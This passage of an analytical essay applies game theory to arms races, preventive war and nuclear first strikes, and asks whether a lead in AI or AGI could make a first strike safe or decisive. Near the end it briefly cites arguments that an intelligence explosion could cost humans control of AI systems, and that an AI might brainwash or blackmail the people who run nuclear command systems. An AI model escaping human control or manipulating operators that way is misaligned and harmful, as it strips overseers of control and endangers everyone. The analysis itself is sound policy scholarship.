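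How long the rivals wait depends on how fast the reward for leading grows compared with the reward for following. In Hendricks's approximation, if the reward for leading grows twice as fast, a 1 per cent doubt about a rival's ability makes both wait through a tenth of the time between the earliest profitable date and the leader's ideal one. If it grows only a ninth faster, the same doubt makes them wait through 63 per cent of that time. Small doubts about a rival's ability thus slow the race, whereas small doubts about how a rival valued peace could start a war when the decision was whether to use the weapon.

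Hendricks also cites an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey with a similar game. The theory predicts that the first player will end the game at once, but that happened in only 37 of 662 games. The results fitted a model in which players thought there was a small chance that their opponent was an altruist who would not move first.

Uncertainty about the technology itself can also make both sides wait. Weeds compares such rivals to marathon runners who keep pace with one another and put off the sprint. Tan, who cites this comparison, applies pre-emption to AI in a model where a catastrophe would harm both sides.

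### When the laggard gives up

In these models the follower eventually gets the technology, whereas the loser of a patent race gets nothing and may decide not to race at all. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

For example, suppose two firms take turns to advance towards a prize of 10. Taking one step in a turn costs 1, two steps cost 4, three cost 9 and four cost 16. A firm three steps from the end can therefore finish in one turn and gain 1, but a firm four steps away would lose 6 by doing so. Suppose A needs four steps, B needs five, and A moves first. A takes one step. If B then pays 4 to draw level, A will finish immediately for 9 and B will have wasted its money. B therefore gives up, and A takes its remaining three steps one at a time, spending 4 in all.

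A lead of one step decides this race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) found that an arbitrarily small head start can decide a race, depending on whether the firm behind can leapfrog the leader. Luck also gives the player behind a reason to continue. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) modelled a race with uncertain progress and found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap closes. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) describes a kind of tug-of-war in which effort falls sharply once one player has a lead, although neither stops trying.

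States have less reason than firms to give up. A firm that drops out of a patent race forgoes the prize, but a state that drops out of an arms race may also be coerced or attacked. In the two-stage game, the difference between coming first and second is 20p, twice the value of the prize alone. Suppose that in the example both runners are four steps from the end, and only B would lose 10 by coming second. B has 20 at stake, so it would gain by spending 16 to finish at once. A has only 10 at stake and would not, so A drops out even if it moves first. Vickers found a related advantage for a player who only wants to stop the other from winning.

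A state that is too far behind to catch up may attack before the leader's weapon is ready. In the two-stage game, a state left behind expects to lose 9 if p is 0.9. If a conventional attack brings a loss of 3 but has a 70 per cent chance of stopping the leader's programme, attacking lowers the expected loss to 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.7. If p is only 0.3, the same attack raises the expected loss from 3 to 3.9. A long monopoly window therefore gives the state that is behind a reason to attack as well as to race.

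### Preventive war

War is costly, so two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives reasons why they sometimes can't. One is that a state that is becoming stronger can't bind itself to make modest demands later.

In his model, A and B divide something worth 1 in every period. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and rises to p₂ from the next period on. A war costs B the amount c, and both sides value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff today. From the next period, A will demand a share of p₂ + c(1 − δ), which is the most B will concede without fighting. The best A can do for B in the meantime is to let it have everything in the first period. B will still prefer to attack at once if

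δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 30 to 80 per cent, δ is 0.9 and B loses 1 from a war. Having everything for ever is worth 10. If B fights now, its 70 per cent chance of winning is worth 7, or 6 after subtracting the loss from war. If it waits, it gets 1 in the first period and a tenth of the total in each later one, worth 1.9 altogether. The left side of the condition is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks. B loses so little from war that it would attack even if A's chance rose only from 30 to 35 per cent.

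The formula applies only while A's later demand is for less than everything. In the example, A can demand everything once a war would cost B more than 2. Peace is then worth 1 to B and war is worth 7 minus its cost, so B attacks only if the war costs it less than 6. If A can already do more than 6 in damage by retaliating, B will not launch a preventive attack, however fast A pulls ahead.

In Fearon's account, B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. In his reading, the war over Kuwait aimed to stop Iraq from gaining bargaining power through its control of oil, and nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States. German leaders in 1914 likewise feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but both sides knew that Austria would have to accept a more aggressive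 Russian policy there once Russia was stronger.

B has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to fight now. A can also protect itself by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it to B. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation this way, since a state that gained territory sometimes let others gain too, which gave them less reason to attack it. By the same reasoning, a state ahead in a weapons race may be safer if it slows down or shares what it has.

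Fearon's argument explains why a declining state attacks, but does less to explain wars started by rising ones. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in his model a rising state should keep the peace while it grows stronger. Yet they count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak and rising states that went to war. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before a state develops artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human abilities. It argues that there is a significant risk of war in this period. The essay calls such a war pre-emptive, but an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later is preventive.

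### Does a safe first strike need hostile motives?

Large first-strike advantages create a similar commitment problem, and Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism lies behind preventive war and pre-emptive attack. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to kill the other by stealth, without risk, but prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Their choice of whether to attack is a prisoner's dilemma. Repeated play doesn't help, because the victim of a surprise attack may not survive to play another round.

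In Fearon's model of war between states, no peaceful settlement can hold if the advantage of attacking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose A has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 30 per cent chance if B does, and war costs each side 15 per cent of the value of what they are fighting over. Attacking first is then worth 40 per cent of that value, while the combined costs are only 30 per cent, so at least one side will want to attack whatever settlement they agree on.

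Fearon doubted that leaders often face such an extreme case. Even the leaders of July 1914 had previously lived at peace with the same military technology. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages make war easier to start by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would keep. He was also sceptical of treating pre-emption as a stag hunt, since two states that only needed to coordinate could talk to each other. But talk may not be enough, because a side that plans to strike would also promise restraint. In the stag hunt of the earlier sections, that side gets −2 if its rival holds still and −4 if its rival strikes too, so it wants its rival to hold still. Fearon describes the same difficulty in bargaining, where a state learns nothing from a statement that its rival would make in any case.

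Bostrom thinks ordinary governments would be drawn into nuclear war in a scenario he calls "safe first strike." He imagines a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion destroys other weapons over a much wider area than it really does, and missile launches are so hard to detect that neither side can launch on warning. Whichever side struck first would destroy the other and survive relatively unscathed.

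He classes this as a vulnerability of civilisation because powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A handful of nuclear powers would not be so alarming, he argues, if only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear strike would choose to. The danger is greater when the incentives appeal to governments with ordinary motives, which may strike because they fear being struck.

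We can test this claim with the earlier payoffs for a lone attacker who escapes unharmed. Each side gets 0 if it strikes alone or if neither side strikes, −4 if both strike, and −8 if only its rival strikes, so neither side gains from conquest. Suppose a government dislikes mass killing and counts it as a loss of m whenever it strikes. If it thinks its rival will attack with probability q, it expects −8q from waiting and −4q − m from striking, so it strikes when q is above m/4. With m = 1, it strikes if it thinks the chance of attack is above 25 per cent. If m is 4 or more, it never strikes, even when it is sure its rival will.

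So a government without hostile motives can strike first, but only if it is afraid and its dislike of killing is weak compared with the danger. Bostrom explains the fear by assuming a world with a wide range of human motives and no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. A peaceful government may then strike because it suspects that another is not peaceful. In a second version, he imagines that a large nuclear attack brings great economic gains. A government could then strike without being afraid, but it would have to be willing to kill for profit.

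Peaceful motives also change the race to build. Two states that would never exploit a lead don't gain the prize of 10 by winning, but each may think there is a chance h that the other would exploit one. Racing alone has a payoff of −2, so neither wants to start. If the rival races, staying behind has an expected loss of 10ph. Racing as well has an expected loss of 2 + 5ph, because the state has an even chance of coming second. It therefore joins the race when ph is above 0.4. With p = 0.9, each would have to think the other more than 44 per cent likely to exploit a lead. Fear alone can therefore produce a stag hunt, but in this game a prisoner's dilemma arises only if the states want the prize.

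Fear of a rival and ambition can both drive the same weapons programme. Bostrom thinks that if the Manhattan Project's scientists had put the chance of the bomb igniting the atmosphere at 1 per cent, and had needed ten more years to settle the question, the project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear of a Nazi nuclear monopoly. Many of the scientists justified their work by the danger that Germany would get the bomb first, but they kept working after Germany was defeated.

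## Could defences, disarming strikes or a lead in AI make a first strike safe?

Once a rival can retaliate, a first strike is safe only if the attacker can stop the retaliation. The attacker could destroy the rival's weapons before launch, shoot them down in flight, or block the order to fire. With the earlier figures for a first strike (a prize of 10, a cost of 1 and damage of 100), the attacker needs about a 92 per cent chance of stopping all retaliation for the strike to be worthwhile.

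### Shooting down the retaliation

Even a small threat from the victim is enough to deter a first strike, as long as the chance of retaliation is above 8.2 per cent.

In *Is Nuclear Deterrence Rational, and Will Star Wars Help?*, Brams modelled the threat of retaliation in a game based on chicken. Each side chooses how likely it is to strike first and how likely it is to retaliate if struck. An attacker may doubt that the victim will retaliate, because retaliating could leave the victim worse off than absorbing a limited attack. Brams compared this game with a version in which defences, such as President Reagan's planned "Star Wars" missile shield, limit how much each side can attack and retaliate.

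On the figures above, if the victim is certain to retaliate, a shield makes deterrence fail only if its chance of stopping the whole retaliation is above 92 per cent. If the attacker sees only an even chance that the victim will retaliate, that threshold falls to 84 per cent. Brams and his co-author Marc Kilgour came to regard shields as destabilising.

*Defensive Weapons and Star Wars* models nuclear powers that meet repeatedly and keep the peace by threatening to punish an attack. In the model, peace is just as easy to sustain when both sides have shields as when neither does, but a shield on only one side is destabilising. Suppose an attack gains 10 and the punishment costs 15. If both sides have shields that stop half of any attack, the gain falls to 5 and the punishment to 7.5, so attacking still doesn't pay. If only one side has a shield, that side still gains 10 by attacking but loses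 only 7.5 when punished, so attacking pays.

In that arithmetic, the victim's arsenal survives the first attack intact. In *Star Wars*, a published debate from the 1980s, John Pike argued that if both sides had leaky defences, whoever struck first could greatly limit the damage from retaliation. Lionel Abel, another participant, couldn't see how equal defences would create an inequality. George Chapline knew of no rigorous argument against a leaky defence that only one side had.

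To answer Abel, suppose each side has 100 missiles with one warhead each. A first strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile, and a shield has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each warhead.

| What protects the attacker | Average number of warheads that land | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Shield only | 20 | Almost 0 |
| First strike only | 5 | 0.6% |
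| First strike and shield | 1 | 37% |

The two sides are equal, but striking first is now much better than striking second, because the shield is valuable against the few missiles that survive a first strike and nearly useless against a full attack. Even so, 37 per cent is far below the 92 per cent that the attacker needs. To reach 92 per cent, its shield would have to stop 98 per cent of the surviving warheads.

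Defences that protect missiles, unlike those that protect cities, make a first strike less safe. If the attacker in the example aims two warheads at each missile and the victim's defences stop half the warheads, 37 missiles survive the first strike instead of 5. *A model of defense-protected build-down* (1989) uses this effect in a disarmament plan that one side can begin alone. Each superpower first improves the defences around its missiles, and then the two take turns cutting their forces while keeping the level of deterrence they want.

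The American government later argued for missile defence as a way to keep its commitments, not to strike first. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, quotes Walter Slocombe, a defence official under President Clinton, who warned that without defences, aggressors might think they could make the United States abandon those commitments by threatening its cities. Powell agreed that missile defence would leave the United States a little freer to act and that rogue states would back down more often. But he warned that the United States would also press its interests harder in a crisis, which could increase the risk of a nuclear attack on it.

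Suppose the United States stands firm in one crisis out of ten, and each time it does, there is a 4 per cent risk that a rogue state launches a nuclear missile. The expected number of nuclear hits over ten crises is 0.04. A shield that stops half of all missiles would halve this figure if nothing else changed. But suppose that, with the shield, the United States stands firm in five crises out of ten, while the rogue state's greater caution reduces the risk of a launch to 3 per cent each time. The expected number of hits then rises to 0.075, even though the shield stops half of the missiles. A shield can therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never makes a first strike safe.

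### Why the superpowers limited missile defences

A shield also has to keep working after the rival responds to it. In the 1960s, the US Army wanted to protect American cities with a system called Nike-X. Its planners assumed that the Soviet Union would aim two missiles at each target, each with nine decoys, so the defenders would see 20 objects. They planned to fire two interceptors at each object, or 40 per target, and calculated that this was a good bargain. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, pointed out that the Soviet Union had the last move. It could aim its missiles at undefended cities or concentrate them on a few defended ones, and the Americans would not know which cities it had chosen.

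Kent used a method that Robert Prim and Thornton Read had worked out at Bell Labs in 1957. Extra interceptors at one target bring diminishing returns. If one warhead is heading for a city and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, the first interceptor raises the city's chance of survival from 0 to 50 per cent, the second to 75 and the third to 87.5. Prim and Read therefore spread the interceptors according to the value of each target, so that an attacker would do about the same damage per missile wherever it aimed. This let Kent estimate how much a defence could protect on a given budget without guessing the Soviet plan of attack.

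The results showed that to save 90 per cent of its population, the United States would have to spend $17 billion on defence for every $10 billion the Soviet Union spent on missiles. After analysts corrected the official dollar-rouble exchange rate, the ratio rose to about six to one. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, also saw that even a shield that saved 70 per cent of the population would invite the reply "Only 60 million dead." He turned against large-scale missile defence, and this reasoning helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the two superpowers limited their missile defences.

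The cost argument depends on the rival's budget. If a shield costs six times as much as the missiles it stops, a rival with a similar budget can always defeat it by building more missiles, leaving both sides poorer and no safer. But a country that can spend ten times as much as its rival could stay ahead even at that ratio, so a shield against a rogue state is more plausible than one against Russia.

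### Destroying the weapons before launch

Putting several warheads on each missile makes it easier to destroy an enemy's silos and still have missiles left. Suppose each side has 100 missiles, each in its own silo, and two warheads aimed at a silo have a 95 per cent chance of destroying it. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires its whole force destroys about 48 missiles and has none left to face the other 52. If each carries five, the attacker can fire 40 missiles, destroy about 95 and keep 60 in reserve. The United States and Russia agreed in the START II treaty to ban land-based missiles with more than one warhead, but the treaty never took effect.

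The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006) that the United States might be able to destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. They used standard unclassified formulas to model a surprise attack in peacetime. They assigned the most accurate American weapons to the most hardened targets, and the fastest to the forces that could react most quickly. They also aimed at least one submarine-launched warhead or cruise missile at every Russian weapon system, because Russia would have had great trouble seeing these coming.

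The modelled American attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and land-based long-range missile. The result held even if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than assumed, if only 70 per cent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder. Lieber and Press added that this result did not guarantee that a real attack would succeed.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of peacetime. In a crisis, when a leader would be most tempted to strike, Russia could send its submarines to sea and disperse its mobile launchers. The modelled errors are also ones that more warheads can overcome, whereas sending twice as many warheads to the same place does not help if the attacker has a submarine's position wrong. Destroying everything is also much harder than destroying nearly everything. For a 92 per cent chance of eliminating 100 separate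 weapons, the attacker needs about a 99.9 per cent chance against each. Such a strike would also use far more than the hundred or so weapons that Pearce and Denkenberger thought any state could safely use, although their estimate concerned explosions over cities.

A contagious biological weapon raises a similar problem, because it can spread back to the attacker. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon says one reason states may hold back from using such weapons is that it's hard to keep their own people from getting sick. A state that could reliably protect its own population would remove that obstacle, though not the threat of retaliation. Fearon thinks genetic variation and the complexity of immune systems would make a selective weapon hard to make, but he doesn't rule it out.

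### What AI might change

Submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly because an attacker doesn't know where they are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that AI could make them much easier to find by improving intelligence work. They also suggest that fast autonomous weapons could knock out command systems, or the nuclear weapons themselves, before the victim could respond. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that other analysts have similar fears, including that AI could build a missile defence that stops every missile.

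Modest improvements in several systems could together make a first strike much safer for the attacker. In the earlier example with 100 missiles, suppose AI raises the chance of destroying each missile on the ground from 95 to 99 per cent, and the chance of intercepting each survivor from 80 to 95 per cent. The chance that no warhead lands then rises from 37 to 95 per cent, which is more than the attacker needs. But this calculation assumes that failures are independent, that the attacker knows these percentages, and that the victim does nothing in response.

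Fearon disputes all of these assumptions. He argues that if people can credit AGI with any power that physics allows, they can imagine endless threats and no defence against them. He thinks it is more useful to ask what even a superintelligent system would struggle to do. To overcome nuclear deterrence, the owner of such a system would need either a reliable disarming strike or an almost perfect defence, and he thinks both are unlikely.

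A disarming strike would have to destroy several submarines at about the same time, along with mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If 1,000 independent steps all had to succeed, each would need a success rate of about 99.99 per cent for the whole strike to have a 92 per cent chance of success. Backup systems would lower the success rate each step needs, but the attacker would still be relying on an untested estimate of the overall odds.

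The lack of a test can deter an attack. Suppose an AI system estimates a 99 per cent chance of success, but the country's leader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is only 50 per cent. The leader's overall estimate is then 89 per cent, which is too low to justify attacking. Wohlstetter's objection to relying on uncertainty does not apply here, because the attacker is the one who is uncertain.

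It does not deter a leader who is frightened enough. If waiting has an expected loss of 20 because the rival may attack, the chance of success needed to justify a strike falls from 92 to 74 per cent, so an 89 per cent chance is enough. Fearon likewise thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely, and sees more danger in two sides' fear of each other during an intense crisis.

### How a threatened state could respond

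If a state's weapons become easier to find, it can hide them among decoys. Suppose it has 20 launchers and adds 180 decoys that an attacker can't tell apart from them. An attacker with 100 weapons that never miss would have less than one chance in a million of hitting all 20 launchers. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be beyond any computer, and that decoys can make the problem arbitrarily harder.

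If a commander decides at random where to send a launcher, for example by tossing a coin in private, an AI system can't predict the result, however intelligent it is, because it lacks the information. Submarines could also hide where enemy forces can't follow. Andrew Lim, whom Fearon cites, suggests that if the oceans became transparent, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep them in Lake Baikal.

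States can protect their command systems by isolating them more strictly from outside networks, and by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Even a successful cyberattack on communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the command system, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five worst problems.

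Missile defence faces the same difficulty that Kent found with Nike-X, because an attacker can adapt by adding decoys, using missiles that change course unpredictably, or delivering nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences and the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

But these countermeasures take time, and a state may not realise that it needs them. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that stay as they are. He expects the threatened state to respond, but says that how quickly and successfully it did so would depend on politics and organisation, and that some responses could be costly or dangerous. His argument is therefore stronger for the long run than for the first months after a breakthrough.

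A more basic objection is that people can't judge what a superintelligent system could do. Rendall and colleagues discuss a comparison between people in this position and gorillas trying to imagine how humans might defeat them. This uncertainty weakens any confident claim that nuclear deterrence will survive. It also weakens the case for racing, since a government can't count on such a system to disarm a rival if it can't judge what the system could do. Fearon adds that racing for godlike powers would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

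In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also expect nuclear deterrence to survive advances in AI. Rendall and colleagues note that AI might even make some nuclear forces harder to destroy.

### When a false belief is enough

Even if Fearon is right, the danger remains. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on leaders' beliefs about how close a country is to AGI than on how close it actually is. A government that expects its rival to gain an irresistible weapon may attack first, even if the weapon would never have worked.

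In the earlier stag hunt, a side strikes only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to attack. If it wrongly comes to believe that AI would let the rival destroy most of its weapons on the ground, that threshold can fall to one third, even though the rival's forces haven't changed. The rival may know it lacks this capability, but it can't easily prove this.

A frightened state may also make its forces quicker to fire. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states that fear for their weapons to move towards hair-trigger alert and to take ambiguous warnings more seriously. Rendall and colleagues add that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. In the example, if such measures raised the risk of a mistaken launch from 20 to 40 per cent, the risk would exceed the new limit of one third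 and the other side would have reason to strike first.

Fear of AI need not lead to war. Mueller points out that leaders usually avoid risks they know to be large, and that the harm from a war between great powers is obvious. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. They also note that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles or aircraft, so two governments may disagree widely about who is ahead.

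Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military power. But he doubts the American government could do much to calm expectations, because AI companies have strong incentives to raise them in order to attract investment.

### Would the first to build AGI dominate everyone else?

Some advocates of racing expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. They think AGI would automate most work and speed up research, and that the country would turn the resulting wealth and technology into military power.

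Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough. If AI improves in steps, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore need a large lead, which would be hard to keep. More computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so catching up may be easier than pushing ahead. Followers can also train their systems on the outputs of the leader's, and spies can steal a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at the second or third of five security levels, the fifth of which can stop the best-funded state operations. Rivals might also sabotage or attack the leading project.

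Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. They add that even a country with a temporary lead would be unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last, and so would have less reason to gamble on it.

The main reply is that progress may speed up sharply once AI systems do AI research. Each generation could then design a better one, a process known as an intelligence explosion, and a lead of a few months could become very large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better algorithms might escape the diminishing returns on computing power and data, and that AI might help companies improve their security. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding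 agents.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that an intelligence explosion would also make humans more likely to lose control of the systems, so that no country would hold the advantage. Their answer differs from the others because they accept that a very large lead may open up, and dispute only whether the country that built the system would benefit.

In the two-stage game from the previous section, the leader gains only if its lead lasts long enough to use. If it needs a time T to turn the lead into a gain, and the lead lasts for an average time L, the leader's chance of succeeding is p = e^(−T/L).

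| Time needed to exploit the lead (T) | Average lead of 6 months | Average lead of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 1 year | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 3 years | 0.002 | 0.22 |

Racing was worthwhile in that game when p was above 0.2. People who expect an intelligence explosion put T at weeks or months, so on their view even a short lead is worth racing for. Fearon expects delays between an idea and its military use, because people still have to build factories, settle on designs and train forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who draw a similar lesson from earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

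The table also assumes that the rival can't retaliate until it catches up in AI. But the United States and China can already retaliate with nuclear weapons, whichever is ahead. The winner would have to overcome the other's nuclear weapons before it could exploit its lead against that country. If it has a 10 per cent chance of finding a way, the most favourable figure for a six-month lead falls from 0.85 to 0.085, and racing is no longer worthwhile unless the prize is much larger.

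Wealth alone would not solve this problem. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States. The United States has stronger nuclear and other forces but has not been able to stop North Korea's weapons programme, and Fearon thinks North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A lead in AI could still help a country defeat a state without nuclear weapons, or seize territory that a nuclear rival doesn't consider vital.

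Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their doubts in a payoff table. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of racing. They also lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates think. Each cell gives the payoff of the side that is choosing:

| | Rival refrains | Rival races |
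|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing is still as good as refraining if the rival refrains, and better if the rival races. A side with any doubt that its rival will refrain therefore still does better by racing. The game would become a stag hunt only if the payoff from racing alone were below 3. If it were 2.5, for example, a side would refrain as long as it put the chance of the rival racing below one-third.

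But they warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. They also argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, which a table of simultaneous choices leaves out. With the payoffs above, refraining is better if it reduces the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for instance from 90 per cent to below 60. With the original payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, it would have to bring that chance below 27 per cent. In either case, the rival has to see the restraint and believe in it before making its own choice.

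## Have states and experimental subjects behaved as the models predict?

In the first nuclear race, the United States couldn't see whether its rival was racing at all.

### The race against a German bomb

The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because scientists and officials feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. *Historical Trends on Preemption* describes the project as a race against "supposed parallel efforts in Nazi Germany." Germany had in fact decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme.

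This beginning fits the version of the two-stage game in which a state that does not want to exploit a lead joins a race only out of fear. American leaders had good reason to think that Germany was racing and would exploit a lead.

The same version predicts that the Americans would stop once the threat was gone, but they didn't. By the end of 1944, American intelligence officers in Europe had learned that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but very few of his colleagues followed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

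Fear of Germany can't explain the last months of the project. By then the government had already spent most of the money, so a motive too weak to start the project could still justify finishing it. In the two-stage game, racing costs 2, and a state that has already spent 1.8 will finish the weapon for any benefit above 0.2. A chance to shorten the war with Japan would have been enough, and so would some leverage over the Soviet Union. The last months therefore don't prove that American leaders had wanted to dominate other countries from the start.

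### Why the United States did not attack during its monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them too. Fearon's condition for preventive war predicts that a state in this position will attack unless its losses from war would be too great. Some American officers wanted a preventive war, and for a time the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten one. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, these calls "never got a serious hearing," probably above all because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars.

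The United States also faced practical obstacles. It had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, with about 30 aircraft able to drop them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed the existing plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously hinder its army from advancing into Western Europe. So even without atomic bombs, the Soviet Union could retaliate with its army.

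Suppose that an attack would itself mean a loss of 1 and have a 20 per cent chance of stopping that advance, and that losing Western Europe would mean a loss of 20. By the formula for the strike threshold, victory would have to be worth more than (1 + 0.8 × 20)/0.2 = 85 to justify an attack, which is over four times the value of Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

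Moral aversion and military weakness both predict that the United States would not attack during its nuclear monopoly, so those years can't show which mattered more. The following years are a slightly better test. By 1953 the United States had over 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union had far fewer, yet the American government still rejected preventive war. This suggests that norms had some independent influence, although by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated with atomic bombs.

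The United States also gained less from its nuclear monopoly than the prize of 10 in the two-stage game would suggest. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. A state may therefore race for a weapon because it overestimates what the weapon will let it do.

### The hydrogen bomb and an offer of restraint

After the Soviet test, the American government had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super." The Atomic Energy Commission expected such a bomb to destroy 100 square miles or more, according to its report in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

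In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee under J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted more ordinary atomic bombs but opposed the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, saw a chance for the United States to provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war," as quoted in Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. They also believed that if the Soviet Union used a Super, retaliating with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective as using a Super. Milestone Documents notes that nobody yet knew whether a Super would work, and that trying to build one would take resources away from atomic bombs.

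The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate statement asking the president to declare it wrong to begin developing such a weapon and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one. They thought the United States could probably detect a rival's test without inspections, and could retaliate with atomic bombs if a rival broke the pledge. Fermi later testified that he had wanted to try for an agreement first and, if that failed, to go ahead with regret, which is the best strategy in a stag hunt.

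In a prisoner's dilemma, the proposal would have depended much more on retaliation than on detection. Suppose the Soviet Union had secretly built a Super and needed a year to exploit its lead, while the United States needed two years on average to catch up after detecting the test. The chance of exploiting the lead, p, would have been 0.61, well above 0.2, the limit in the two-stage game beyond which cheating is worthwhile. But if American atomic bombs had left the Soviet Union only a 10 per cent chance of exploiting its lead safely, p would have been 0.06, and cheating would not have been worthwhile.

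Some of the advisers were open to changing their positions. The majority wrote that nobody should ever produce a Super, but in 1954 testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said the advisers had told the commission that their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. According to one official's later account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. This reasoning, like that of the British railway memorandum of 1903, leaves out the case in which neither side builds.

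Nobody made the offer, so we can't know how Stalin would have answered. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the Soviet Union would have raced no matter what the United States did, as in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock.

The outcome does support the committee on one point. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union didn't test a comparable design until November 1955. During those three years, the United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor forced it to give up anything vital. But the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and was working hard to catch up, so this doesn't show that a country could safely have stayed behind for good.

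### How often do states strike first?

Fearon's bargaining model predicts that pre-emptive war should be rare, as Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* points out. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) found only three pre-emptive wars among the 67 interstate wars from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

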